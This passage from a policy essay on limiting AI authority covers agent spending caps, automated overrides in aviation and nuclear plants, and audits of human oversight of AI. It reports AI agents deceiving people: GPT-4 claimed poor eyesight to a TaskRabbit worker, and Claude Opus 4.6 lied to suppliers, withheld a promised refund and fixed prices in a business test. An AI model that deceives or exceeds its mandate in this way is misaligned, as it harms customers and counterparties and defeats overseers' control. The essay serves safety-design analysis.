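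**Human intermediaries.** A person can open an account, sign a contract or make a payment for an agent. In a 2023 test, GPT-4 messaged a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to get help with a puzzle meant to keep bots out. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have poor eyesight. The testers helped GPT-4 use the site, so it did not act fully independently. The test still illustrates why a cap on the agent's spending should count purchases it pays people to make, but cannot count purchases they make with their own money.

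If a spending cap counts only immediate payments, an agent with a $500 cap can buy $2,000 of goods on credit from a shop that accepts four equal instalments. The cap should count everything the agent commits its owner to pay. The FCA has named agents that arrange borrowing among its main concerns.

**Income the agent earns.** An agent that sells something can have the buyer pay into an account that its spending cap doesn't cover. Its owner can require all income to go into an account that the agent can view but not spend from. This works as long as customers know where to pay, but strangers can also give an agent money. In 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen sent $50,000 in bitcoin to support Truth Terminal, a chatbot that posted on social media, and other people later sent it tokens that were at one point worth more than $1 million. Its developer controlled the wallet, but a different developer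 might have given the chatbot the key.

Each of these routes is slower or riskier for a misaligned agent than spending from its owner's account, so the cap still gives people more time to notice.

### Agents that run businesses

Researchers are starting to test how much money an agent could earn by itself. In February 2025, Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, published a simulation called Vending-Bench. An agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine, ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee of $2. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, finished with an average of about $2,200 in cash and stock, compared with $844 for the one person who tried it. But every model failed in some runs. In one, the agent acted as if it had closed the business and tried to report the continuing fee to the FBI as a cybercrime.

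A harder version from November 2025 lasts a simulated year and includes dishonest suppliers. Gemini 3 Pro led at first with about $5,500, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached about $8,000 in February 2026. Andon Labs thinks a good strategy could earn about $63,000. Later models have probably closed some of that gap.

Claude Opus 4.6 was told in a test to do whatever it took to maximise its balance. It promised a customer a refund and never sent it, lied to suppliers, and, in a version of the test with competing agents, arranged to fix prices. A spending cap would not have prevented any of this, since withholding a refund, for example, reduces spending.

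In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs had a Claude model run a small shop with real customers in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in spring 2025. The model turned down $100 for drinks that cost $15, sold metal cubes at a loss and for a time told customers to pay into an account it had made up. The shop's net worth fell from $1,000 to less than $800.

In the second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, newer models ran the shop with better tools for tracking costs and an AI "chief executive" to supervise them. The shop largely stopped losing money. But staff nearly got it to sign an onion futures contract, which American law forbids, and one employee convinced it that staff had elected another person as chief executive. When *The Wall Street Journal* tried a similar machine in its newsroom, reporters used forged company documents to persuade it to give away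 its goods. It also bought a games console and a live fish, and ended up more than $1,000 in debt.

These tests suggest that ordinary persuasion is enough to hijack an agent that runs a business. A spending cap set by the bank would have limited the newsroom's purchases, since no forged document given to the agent could change it. The cap would not have protected the stock, so a shop also needs a minimum price that the agent cannot lower and a limit on the value of goods it can give away.

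They are weaker evidence about catastrophe. Turning $500 into $8,000 in a year is a sixteenfold gain, but 10,000 copies of the agent could not all repeat it in the same market, because they would compete for the same customers. A few agents with a scarce skill, such as finding security flaws that companies pay to learn about, might earn much more.

### What the brake costs

Agents could be very useful to people who neglect their finances. The Mills Review estimates that British savers have £300 billion in accounts that pay little interest, and says that only 9% of consumers use traditional financial advice. A household that keeps $10,000 at 0.1% instead of 3.3% loses $320 a year in interest, so completely banning agents from moving money could be expensive for such households.

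A cap costs the same household very little. If its agent can move only $500 a day, transferring the $10,000 takes 20 days and loses about $9 in interest. The household could avoid that loss by approving the whole transfer once. Most people seem to want something between a ban and full freedom. More than half of British consumers use AI for some financial advice, but only about 2% are comfortable with it making fully autonomous decisions, according to a panel discussion summarised by techUK (2026), a trade association.

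Businesses need higher limits. An agent that orders $40,000 of stock a week for a restaurant chain could not work with a cap of $500 a day. The bank could set the cap a little above the company's normal spending with its regular suppliers and ask a person to approve larger orders or new payees. That will delay some legitimate purchases, especially before a busy holiday.

Like other limits on authority, a cap on how much money an agent can move protects less against deliberate catastrophe than against ordinary losses, because a wealthy criminal doesn't need the agent's money and a very capable misaligned system might steal some. Even so, the cap costs little to implement.

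Limits that are too strict can also make agents harder to monitor. If a bank doesn't allow agents, customers can give an agent their own password, as some already do. The agent then has all of the customer's access and no cap of its own. Banks would have more control if they offered agents a separate login with a low limit, and raised the limit for owners whose agents had caused no trouble.

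## Deciding when the machine should override the person

Most limits on AI authority leave the final decision to a person, but some safety devices work only because they act without human approval. Examples include protective relays on the power grid and the systems that shut down nuclear reactors. Sometimes safety even requires that people be unable to stop the machine. Disasters have happened both because nothing overrode a person's mistake and because a machine overrode a person who was right.

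### The F-16 and the Boeing 737 MAX

Fighter pilots sometimes fly undamaged aircraft into the ground. These crashes account for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*. The pilots either react too late or cannot react at all, according to Air Combat Command, which runs the US Air Force's fighters. A hard turn, for example, can drain blood from a pilot's brain and knock them out.

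The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If the path would end in a crash, the system waits until the last moment, then rolls the wings level and pulls up hard. The pilot can override it. Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, credits it with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives a count of 12 pilots and 11 aircraft.

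It is usually hard to prove that a pilot would otherwise have died, but two of the cases are fairly clear. Popular Science describes pilots who passed out over Nevada in January and July 2020 while the software flew their aircraft away from the ground. The US Navy plans to install the system on two of its jet types, according to Aviation Week.

Overriding the pilot is justified largely because the system waits until the last moment. An alert pilot would have pulled up by then, so if the aircraft is still heading for the ground, the danger is probably real and the pilot probably can't respond. A wrong activation usually causes only a brief, unwanted climb.

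The Boeing 737 MAX also had software, called MCAS, that pushed the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilot when a sensor showed the nose pointing too far above the oncoming air. On 29 October 2018, the sensor on Lion Air Flight 610 read about 21 degrees too high. Indonesian investigators found that MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times as the pilots tried to raise it. The plane crashed, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, another MAX, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, crashed after a similar fault, killing 157 people.

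Pilots could stop MCAS by cutting power to the motor that moved the tail. The Ethiopian crew did this, but the plane was flying too fast for them to bring the nose up by hand. They restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise and counter a wrong activation within about four seconds.

American regulators let the MAX fly again in November 2020, after Boeing redesigned MCAS. The original version could repeat one wrong action until the aircraft crashed. The new version compares two sensors, acts only once each time the reading is too high, and cannot push the nose down harder than the pilot can pull it up.

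### Germanwings 9525 and Air France 447

On 24 March 2015, the captain of Germanwings Flight 9525 left the cockpit, and the co-pilot locked the door. French investigators found that the co-pilot then deliberately set the autopilot to descend to 100 feet. About ten minutes later the aircraft hit a mountain in the Alps, killing all 150 people on board. A ground-collision warning sounded before the impact, but the warning system could not steer the aircraft.

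An automatic pull-up might have saved the passengers, but only if the co-pilot could not have switched it off. The F-16's version would not have been enough, because its pilot can override it. A system that no pilot can switch off would be dangerous in other cases, such as when its map was wrong or when a crew whose engines had failed needed to land on a river. An airline could require both pilots to agree before switching it off, but then a pilot whose colleague had collapsed could not do so.

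The cockpit door was itself a device the captain could not override. Airlines had strengthened their doors after the hijackings of September 2001. A person inside could block the emergency code that opened the lock from outside, so the lock protected whoever was in the cockpit, including an insider who meant harm.

Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 after its automation disconnected and left the pilots in control. Ice crystals had blocked the aircraft's speed sensors. The autopilot disconnected, along with the software that normally prevents a stall, a loss of lift that occurs when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle. French investigators found that one pilot pulled the nose up and stalled the aircraft. It hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

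The stall alarm sounded continuously for 54 seconds. It then stopped, even though the stall was getting worse, because the measured speed was so low that the computer treated the angle readings as invalid. When the pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the readings became valid again and the alarm came back.

The crew had not practised flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable speed readings. Pilots who rarely fly by hand may be least ready to do so when the autopilot disconnects. Walsh (2026), in *GA Safety Group Highlights Automation Risks in CFIT Accidents*, reports a similar warning from an American safety group that in small aircraft, relying too much on the autopilot and losing hand-flying skills can contribute to fatal crashes into the ground. When its sensors become unreliable, a system could hold the aircraft at a known angle and engine power for a minute,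 which is roughly what pilots learn to do, while the crew works out what is wrong.

### Reactor shutdown systems

American rules leave little of a reactor's emergency protection to its operators. One design rule requires the protection system to start automatically during foreseeable disturbances to keep the fuel within its limits (NRC, 2013). Under the guidance that the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, has for reviewing these systems, every protective function must start automatically, and the ordinary control system must not be able to block it. Once a protective action begins, it must run to completion. If the shutdown system loses power, it should normally shut the reactor down.

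The U.S. Atomic Energy Commission's *Manual Initiation of Protective Actions* also requires that operators be able to start a protective action by hand. Either a person or a machine can therefore begin a shutdown, but neither should be able to stop it halfway. This works because a shutdown usually leaves the reactor safer, no matter who or what started it.

The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 is strong evidence for this arrangement. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. Emergency pumps started automatically, but operators mistakenly thought the reactor had too much water and cut the flow. About half the core melted. A presidential commission concluded that the accident would have been "a relatively insignificant incident" if the operators had left the emergency cooling on.

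Chernobyl supports the same lesson less clearly than people often suggest. Operators had disabled several safety systems before the explosion on 26 April 1986. The International Atomic Energy Agency's advisory group first accepted that one blocked safeguard, a signal that would have shut down the reactor when its turbines stopped, "would have saved the reactor". The group withdrew that claim in a 1992 report. The operators had followed their procedures in blocking the signal, and leaving it active might only have destroyed the reactor slightly earlier.

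The group reached similar conclusions about two other safeguards. Operators had run the reactor at half power for about 11 hours with its emergency cooling disconnected, which showed a careless attitude to safety but probably did not affect the accident. A safeguard against low water in the steam drums was still working, but at a lower setting.

The emergency shutdown probably made the accident worse. Operators had withdrawn almost all the control rods, which absorb neutrons and slow the nuclear reaction. When the rods began to re-enter the core, the graphite sections below them pushed out water, which briefly sped up the reaction in the lower part of the core. The rods took 18 seconds to go in fully. Engineers had discovered the problem with the graphite sections at another Soviet plant in 1983, but nobody had corrected it.

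A shutdown system has to act while shutting down is still safe. At Chernobyl, the reactor did not shut down automatically when too many control rods were out, and the operators had no convenient display of how much control they had left. An earlier automatic limit might have prevented the disaster. The Soviet authorities later added faster rods and required two keys to bypass the emergency protection.

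Simple devices also fail. Twice in four days in February 1983, the breakers that should have shut down a reactor at the Salem plant in New Jersey failed to open because poor maintenance had left some parts worn. Operators shut the reactor down by hand both times, according to the NRC's *Issue 75*.

### Conflicting orders at Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo plane were on a collision course at the same altitude near Überlingen in southern Germany. An air traffic controller in Zurich told the Russian crew to descend. Seven seconds later, their collision-avoidance system, TCAS, told them to climb, while the Boeing's TCAS told its crew to descend. The Russian crew followed the controller and the Boeing's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended and collided, killing 71 people.

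The controller's order could have worked if the Boeing had stayed level, and the TCAS orders would have worked if both crews had followed them. The controller, who was working alone with some equipment out of service, did not know what TCAS had told the pilots. German investigators also found that the rules on using TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory.

*Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, 2003) explains that pilots at the time were supposed to start a TCAS manoeuvre within five seconds but could ignore it if they were sure it was wrong. International rules changed later that year, and pilots must now follow TCAS even when a controller tells them to do the opposite, unless following it would endanger the aircraft. This is sensible because the two aircraft's systems coordinate their instructions and the controller may have outdated information.

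An override has to cancel the other party's command. If the person and the machine can both keep working the controls, their commands can compete and leave neither with proper control, even if one was given priority in advance. Inagaki describes a 1994 crash at Nagoya, Japan, in which a pilot accidentally switched the autopilot to a mode for abandoning the landing. The pilot pushed the nose down to land, the autopilot compensated by raising it, and the pilot pushed harder.

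### A rule for overriding

Suppose that an alarm has sounded, and a designer has to decide whether the machine should act at once or leave the decision to a person. Let

- *p* be the chance that the alarm is real
- *h* be the chance that the person responds rightly to a real danger
- *k* be the chance that the person rightly holds back on a false alarm
- *M* be the cost of a missed danger
- *F* be the cost of a wrong override.

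If the person decides, there are two ways to go wrong. The person may fail to respond to a real danger, or may act on a false alarm. The expected cost is

p(1 − h)M + (1 − p)(1 − k)F.

If the machine always acts on the alarm, and its action works, the only mistake is to act when the alarm is false. The expected cost is

(1 − p)F.

The machine should act if its expected cost is lower. Subtracting (1 − p)(1 − k)F from both sides leaves the rule:

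**p(1 − h)M > (1 − p)kF.**

The left side is the harm the machine prevents when a person would have missed a real danger. The right side is the harm it causes when a person would have correctly ignored a false alarm.

Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000) proposed a more general version of this comparison in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*. It accounts for how often failures occur, how often the person and the automation each miss failures or raise false alarms, and the harm or benefit of each outcome. The shorter rule applies only after an alarm has sounded, so it leaves out dangers the machine never detects.

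The numbers below are illustrative. The costs are on a separate scale in each row, so only the ratio between *M* and *F* matters.

| Decision | p | h | k | M | F | Harm prevented | Harm added | Should the machine act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pulling up before a ground collision | 0.95 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 100 | 1 | 66.5 | 0.045 | Yes |
| Automatic nuclear retaliation | 0.001 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1 | 100 | 0.0003 | About 90 | No |

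Both results hold over a wide range of *p*. With the other numbers unchanged, the machine should pull the aircraft up if at least 1.3% of its alarms are real. Automatic retaliation would pass only if more than 99.6% of alarms were real.

The least obvious assumption in the nuclear example is that a missed danger does less harm than a wrong override. This assumption fits a country whose weapons would survive an attack, because that country could retaliate later. Someone who thinks failing to respond would be just as bad could set *M* to 100 as well. The harm prevented would then rise to 0.03, still far below 90.

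The rule covers only what happens after an alarm, so it leaves out any attacks that the threat of automatic retaliation might deter. The benefit of deterrence would have to be large to outweigh the risk from false alarms.

### Where the numbers are hardest to know

Engineers can estimate *p* for ground collisions by flying aircraft towards the ground and counting false alarms, but nobody can run a test like this for a nuclear attack. *p* is also hard to estimate when an enemy can fake an alarm, because a warning system might be right 99% of the time in ordinary use and wrong every time someone tries to fool it.

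The chance that a person responds correctly, *h*, can change within seconds. Inagaki modelled an engine failure during take-off. Below a certain speed, the pilot should stop. Above it, the pilot should take off and make an emergency landing, because there may not be enough runway left to stop. The pilot has only a second or two to decide, and the alarm may be false.

Inagaki proved that, under the model's assumptions, neither the pilot nor the computer should always decide whether to abort a takeoff. The pilot should have authority at low speeds, but the computer should take over close to the critical speed if the pilot might hesitate. Showing the pilot "Go" or "Abort" instead of "Engine failure" would help, but in experiments, decisions were less accurate with a better display than with authority shifting between pilot and computer.

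Automation can also lower *h* over time. If pilots stop flying by hand, they will respond worse in tests, and the rule will then favour giving the machine still more authority. A fair test would compare the machine with people who practise regularly, and would count the cost of that practice.

For nuclear warnings, *k* is nearly as uncertain as *p*. Officers held back during the false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983, but three cases are too few to show how often people would hold back. Simulators can provide more data, although people may behave differently when they know an alarm is part of an exercise.

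The harm from a wrong override, *F*, depends on what people can do afterwards. Boeing treated a wrong MCAS activation as manageable because it assumed pilots would quickly correct it. When they could not, the aircraft was lost. Designers should estimate *F* for a confused crew with several alarms sounding, since a broken sensor often sets off more than one.

### Simple devices and general AI

Auto GCAS and a reactor's shutdown system each detect a particular danger and respond with a fixed action, without needing to assess the wider situation. Auto GCAS uses fairly complex calculations, but engineers can still list the conditions that trigger it, test them and work out the worst that a wrong activation could do.

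Learned, general AI is different because it can respond to many situations in ways that nobody programmed. The US Air Force also uses a modified F-16 to test AI. In *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts*, Ryan (2026) reports that the aircraft used infrared sensor data to guide itself into position to intercept another jet. Manoeuvring against a moving aircraft involves many more choices than pulling up to avoid the ground. Success in such tests is evidence that AI can fly well, but little evidence of when it should be able to overrule a pilot.

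The rule also assumes that mistakes happen at random and at a rate that tests can measure, which may not be true of a misaligned system. For a general AI system, *F* should therefore be the harm from the worst action that the override would let it take.

Limiting that action lets the machine act on much less reliable alarms. In the ground-collision example, *F* is 1 and the machine should act even if only 1.3% of its alarms are real. If a wrong override could destroy the aircraft, so that *F* was 100, more than 56% of the alarms would have to be real. A general AI system could watch for unusual dangers and signal a simple device to carry out one fixed protective action. The device would reject any other command, and would also have its own sensors and trigger in case the AI system missed the danger.

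An operator should run a general AI system for a long time without any connection to the controls before giving it even this much authority. Staff would record each time the system would have overridden a person and judge afterwards whether the override would have been right. If the system makes no wrong override in *n* independent hours of operation, the operator can be 95% confident that the true rate of wrong overrides is below about 3/*n* per hour. Showing that the rate is below one in 100,000 hours would take about 300,000 hours without a mistake. A thousand aircraft each flying 300 hours a year could collect that much evidence in a year, but a single power station would need about 34 years of continuous operation.

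That evidence applies only to the version of the model that produced it and to conditions like those in which that version was used. The operator should restart the count after a major update. The operator would also need to test rare emergencies in a simulator, feed the system false data, and hire outside experts to try to trigger a wrong override.

A good record should not be enough by itself to let a machine override a person. The NRC does not accept numerical reliability targets as the only proof that a reactor's protection system is reliable. It also looks at the design, including whether any single failure could prevent the system from working. A general AI system should have to meet the same standard and have a separate way to detect and stop a harmful override. If engineers cannot explain why the system would act only in a real emergency, that is a good reason to confine the override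 to a narrow device.

People should normally be able to cancel an override by a general AI system. An exception would require evidence that cancelling is usually a mistake, and the protective action would have to be safe even when the alarm is false. Shutting down a reactor can meet both conditions, provided the shutdown system works properly, but launching a missile meets neither. Even where an exception applies, people should still be able to switch off the AI system itself. The reactor's shutdown system could complete a shutdown after staff had disconnected the AI that requested it.

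Some engineers object to framing the problem as a contest for control. In a 2026 talk, Amy Pritchett, who heads aerospace engineering at Penn State University, criticised autonomy that "grabs the controls" and leaves people to watch (Aerospace America, 2026). Pritchett wants people and automation to work as a team that shares responsibility. This is often possible. In 1995 the pilots of an American Airlines jet near Cali, Colombia, responded to a ground warning by applying full power, but they had left the speed brakes extended, which slowed their climb, and the aircraft hit a mountain. Inagaki argues that the crash might not have happened if the speed brakes had retracted automatically, since pilots almost never want full power and speed brakes together. Automatic retraction would have helped the pilots climb, as they were already trying to do, without taking the decision from them.

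## Checking whether human oversight is real

Nominal oversight is hard to spot in an organisation's records, because an approval looks the same whether the reviewer studied the case for an hour or clicked without reading it.

### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer's approval means little unless the reviewer has information that does not come from the machine, enough time to use it, the skill to judge the case, the power to refuse, and an employer who does not punish refusals.

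Organisations often lose independent information when they put everything on one screen. An officer who checks a proposed target against the database that produced it will find that they match, even if the database is out of date, as it was for the school in Minab. Asking a second AI model does not help if it reads the same data. Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford University, a former US Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to question where their data came from. She said AI makes it much easier to be confident while seeing less of the sources.

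Reviewers run short of time when software produces recommendations faster than the organisation hires people to check them. Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, says human overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review (quoted in Hindi, 2025, *Green*).

Skill can fade once a machine does most of the work. A 2025 study in Poland followed doctors who had begun using AI to find growths in the bowel. In examinations done without AI, the share in which they found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4% before they began using it to 22.4% afterwards. The study was not a randomised trial, so something else may have contributed to the fall.

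Some reviewers have no real power to refuse. They may be able to record a concern, but the payment or strike goes ahead unless a superior steps in. Habit can have the same effect as a rule against refusing. Horowitz and Kahn (2024) report in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* that an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings contributed to Patriot batteries shooting down allied aircraft in 2003.

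Penalties for refusing are often informal. A bank employee who blocks a legitimate payment will hear from an angry customer the same day, but one who approves a fraudulent payment may never find out. Requiring a two-page form to refuse also penalizes refusal if approving takes one click.

### The Israeli army's Lavender system

The best-known allegation that human oversight was nominal concerns Israeli targeting in Gaza. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), a joint investigation with the news site Local Call, relied on six Israeli intelligence officers who had used AI to generate targets. They described a program called Lavender that gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. They said it marked up to 37,000 people as likely militants early in the war that began in October 2023.

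According to these officers, intelligence staff checked several hundred of Lavender's targets about two weeks into the war and found that it was right about 90% of the time. The army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the underlying intelligence. One senior officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, dozens of times a day, to confirm that the person was male, and said they had "zero added value as a human".

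That check could catch a woman whom Lavender had marked by mistake, but not a policeman whose communications resembled a militant's or a man using a phone that a militant had given him. If the 10% error rate applied to all 37,000 people, about 3,700 were on the list by mistake. The real number could have been higher, because the senior officer said that staff lowered the required score on days when they ran short of targets, and an error rate measured at one score is weak evidence of accuracy at a lower one.

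Lack of time does not fully explain such short checks, since fifty of them take only 17 minutes. Another officer said verifying junior militants was not worth the staff time, which suggests the checks were kept short deliberately. The senior officer also described superiors shouting for more targets, which would discourage anyone from rejecting one.

The army rejects this account. In a statement in The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), it called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, denied using AI to predict whether someone is a terrorist, and said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. An army spokesman said that an intelligence officer and a field commander must both approve each target (Schrader, 2024, *Israel defends using AI database Lavender of alleged Hamas targets*).

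Outside evidence supports the claim that such a tool exists. Human Rights Watch (2024) cites a February 2023 presentation by the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, about a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists". Human Rights Watch believes the tool was either Lavender or another based on the same technology. The presentation is hard to reconcile with the army's denial.

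There is much less evidence about how officers used the tool. Human Rights Watch could not document when and where the army used it, or how far officers combined it with other intelligence. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence institute RUSI, also treats the cursory checks as a claim. It suggests that, if the claim is true, the likely causes are automation bias, pressure to approve targets and fatigue. The figures of 20 seconds and 10% therefore rest on the accounts of anonymous officers. The army's reply does not refute them, since it mostly describes what the rules require, and the officers' complaint is that nobody followed those rules. Logs of how long analysts spent on each target could settle much of the dispute.

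### Experiments on automation bias

Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* argues that the main risks of military AI come more from how people use and over-rely on it than from the technology itself. Automation bias can lead even knowledgeable people to make obvious errors, according to *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), which examines accidents involving Tesla cars, airliners and air defences.

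The psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured this tendency in a 1999 experiment. Students monitored gauges in a simple flight simulator, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event, the students using it responded correctly only 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without one. When the aid wrongly told them to act, they did so about 65% of the time, although the gauges showed that it was wrong.

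Horowitz and Kahn tested a military task on a much larger group, about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether a partly or fully obscured aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. In most rounds they then received advice, which could be wrong, from a source described as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. They could keep or change their answer.

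In Horowitz and Kahn's study, participants changed their answer 23% of the time. The estimated rate of switching after AI advice was 20% among people with the least background in AI, 25% among those with a little more, and 16% among those with the most. The researchers think beginners know enough to trust AI but not enough to see its limits. If so, a short introductory course could make a reviewer worse at checking AI advice.

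Participants who got every practice round right switched less often after AI advice (18% of the time) than those who got every round wrong (more than 25%).

But a switch is not necessarily a mistake, because the advice was sometimes right. The participants were also ordinary members of the public with nothing at stake. Horowitz and Kahn reply that the public is a reasonable stand-in because junior staff usually do this kind of identification, but junior staff would at least have trained for it.

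Horowitz (2026) suggests that automation bias may become less likely as people gain experience with AI. The survey gives this some support, but it compared different people at one time rather than tracking the same people as they gained experience.

A small trial from 2025 is less encouraging. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose and let them consult recommendations from ChatGPT. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of training in AI. Those who received correct recommendations scored about 85% on average, and those who received deliberate errors in three of the six cases scored about 73%. The training did not protect them from bad advice, but the trial had no group without AI, so it does not show whether the doctors would have done better alone.

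People who supervise AI agents face a different problem, approval fatigue, in which they stop reading requests after approving many harmless ones. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of its permission requests. Fatigue could explain this figure, but so could careful users reviewing mostly harmless requests.

In Anthropic's figures from February 2026, new users let the AI agent act without asking in about 20% of sessions, while the most experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in. That may work well for code they can restore, but badly for a payment they cannot reverse.

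People can review each request more carefully when an AI agent asks for approval less often. Anthropic found that confining the agent to a closed-off part of the computer, where most actions are harmless, cut its requests by 84% in internal use. A person who sees 16 requests instead of 100 can spend about six times as long on each.

### Ben Green's objection and Article 14

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Green surveyed 41 policies on human oversight and argued that they rest on the untested assumption that people can provide it. If people can't, Green argued, the policies make matters worse, because an agency can defend a flawed algorithm by pointing to the person who checks it. When something goes wrong, that person takes the blame instead of the officials who chose the algorithm. Green proposed that an agency be required to show, before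 using an algorithm, that it suits the decision and that evidence supports the planned oversight, and then to submit that case to public review.

People sometimes do catch a machine's mistakes. In a 2020 study, Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues examined a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania where a software fault had produced some wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the right ones, even when overriding the tool required a supervisor's approval. They had independent information, because they had heard the call and could look up the family's records.

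The hotline shows that oversight can work, but not that it usually does. Green's criticism applies most strongly to rules that require only that a person be present, and less to rules that require proof that the person catches mistakes, which is close to what Green proposes. Even if the person catches mistakes reliably, that would not settle whether the agency should use the algorithm at all.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act falls between these two kinds of rule. Developers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to:

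- understand the system's limits and notice when it behaves oddly
- interpret its output correctly and remain aware of automation bias
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output
- stop it with a button or a similar procedure.

When a system identifies people remotely, for example by matching faces in a crowd, two qualified people must normally confirm each match separately before anyone acts on it. Article 26 also requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

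These articles cover skill and the power to refuse fairly well. They do not set a minimum time per decision or a share of mistakes that reviewers must catch, and they do not explicitly require a source of information separate from the system. The duty to stay aware of automation bias is probably the weakest part, given how the trained doctors in Pakistan performed. Since the rules for infrastructure will not apply until December 2027, the standards bodies still have time to add a test of whether reviewers catch mistakes.

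### An audit in four steps

An auditor can run such a test now, with the organisation's logs and some deliberately wrong recommendations.

1. **Measure the time per decision.** The auditor should look at the whole spread, because an average of seven minutes could mean that reviewers studied half the cases for 13 minutes and approved the rest in one. The log should also show whether they opened the independent source.
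2. **Count refusals.** The auditor should find out who refused, why, and what happened to them afterwards. If three of ten reviewers made all the refusals and their manager then moved them to other work, the rest will have noticed.
3. **Count reversals.** These include approvals that someone later cancelled as mistakes and refusals that a superior overturned. Nobody may be looking for mistakes among the approvals, so a separate team should re-examine a random sample without knowing what the first reviewer decided.
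4. **Plant known errors.** The auditor mixes wrong recommendations with the ordinary ones and counts how many the reviewers stop. Some known-correct recommendations should go in too, because a reviewer who refuses everything would catch every error.

Airport security has used the last method for many years, by inserting images of weapons into X-ray pictures of real luggage.

Testing reviewers with planted errors requires its own safeguards. If a reviewer approves a planted false target, a separate program must stop the order before it reaches a weapon. An insider could also abuse the test by labelling a genuine warning as planted, so two people should have to approve each entry in the list of planted items.

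### Ten reviewers and 1,000 recommendations

Suppose ten reviewers, each on a twelve-hour shift, share 1,000 recommendations from an AI system. They have

10 × 12 × 60 ÷ 1,000 = 7.2 minutes

for each one, with no breaks. If 10% of the recommendations are wrong and the reviewers catch 30% of those, they stop 30 mistakes and approve 70.

Adding a second reviewer to every case would help less than it seems. If each reviewer independently caught 30% of the mistakes, a pair would catch 51%. But the same ten people would then have only 3.6 minutes per case, so each would probably catch less than 30%. Two people reading the same summary also tend to miss the same mistakes.

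The 30 refusals amount to a refusal rate of 3%. That figure alone proves nothing, because very different teams can produce it.

| Team | Wrong recommendations out of 1,000 | Wrong ones refused | Correct ones refused | Refusal rate | Wrong ones approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches every mistake of a very accurate AI system | 30 | 30 | 0 | 3% | 0 |
| Catches 30% of a less accurate system's mistakes | 100 | 30 | 0 | 3% | 70 |
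| Refuses 3% of recommendations at random | 100 | 3 | 27 | 3% | 97 |

Re-examining a sample of approvals is more useful than demanding a higher refusal rate, which would only encourage reviewers to refuse more cases at random. Among 100 randomly chosen approvals, the auditor would expect to find no mistakes by the first team, about seven by the second and ten by the third.

An organisation can measure its reviewers' catch rate directly by planting errors. To show with 95% confidence that they catch at least 90% of mistakes, it needs to plant at least 29 errors, and with 29 the reviewers must catch them all. Reviewers who caught only 90% of mistakes would catch all *n* planted errors with probability 0.9ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at 29 errors (5.2% for 28, 4.7% for 29).

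Even a team of reviewers who catch 95% of mistakes would pass that test only about 23% of the time. A longer test is fairer because it can allow one miss in 46 planted errors, or two in 61, and still give the same confidence.

Exposing bad oversight takes far fewer planted errors than the full test. Reviewers who catch 90% of mistakes would miss three or more of five planted errors less than 1% of the time, while reviewers who catch 30% would miss that many about 84% of the time. An auditor could therefore start with five and run the full test only if the team does well.

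The result applies to the team as a whole. Testing each of the ten reviewers to the same standard would take 290 planted errors, which the auditor could spread over several months. Spreading them out also keeps them rare. People miss more errors when errors are rare, so a test full of them would overstate how many errors reviewers usually catch. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching images missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did.

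The planted errors must also resemble the mistakes that the AI system makes. Good sources include past incidents, outdated records, swapped identities and faulty sensor readings. Some errors should arrive in the last hours of a shift, when reviewers are tired. Even if reviewers caught every planted error, this would not show that they could resist an AI system deliberately trying to persuade them.

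If the team fails, the quickest remedy is usually to send it fewer recommendations. When a proper check takes 20 minutes, ten reviewers can do 360 in a shift. The organisation can hire 18 more people to cover all 1,000, or let the other 640 wait.

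## Limiting AI influence over the people who decide

An AI system with no authority can still influence a decision, because people who have authority act on its output. In spring 2026, a chatbot's mistake nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East.

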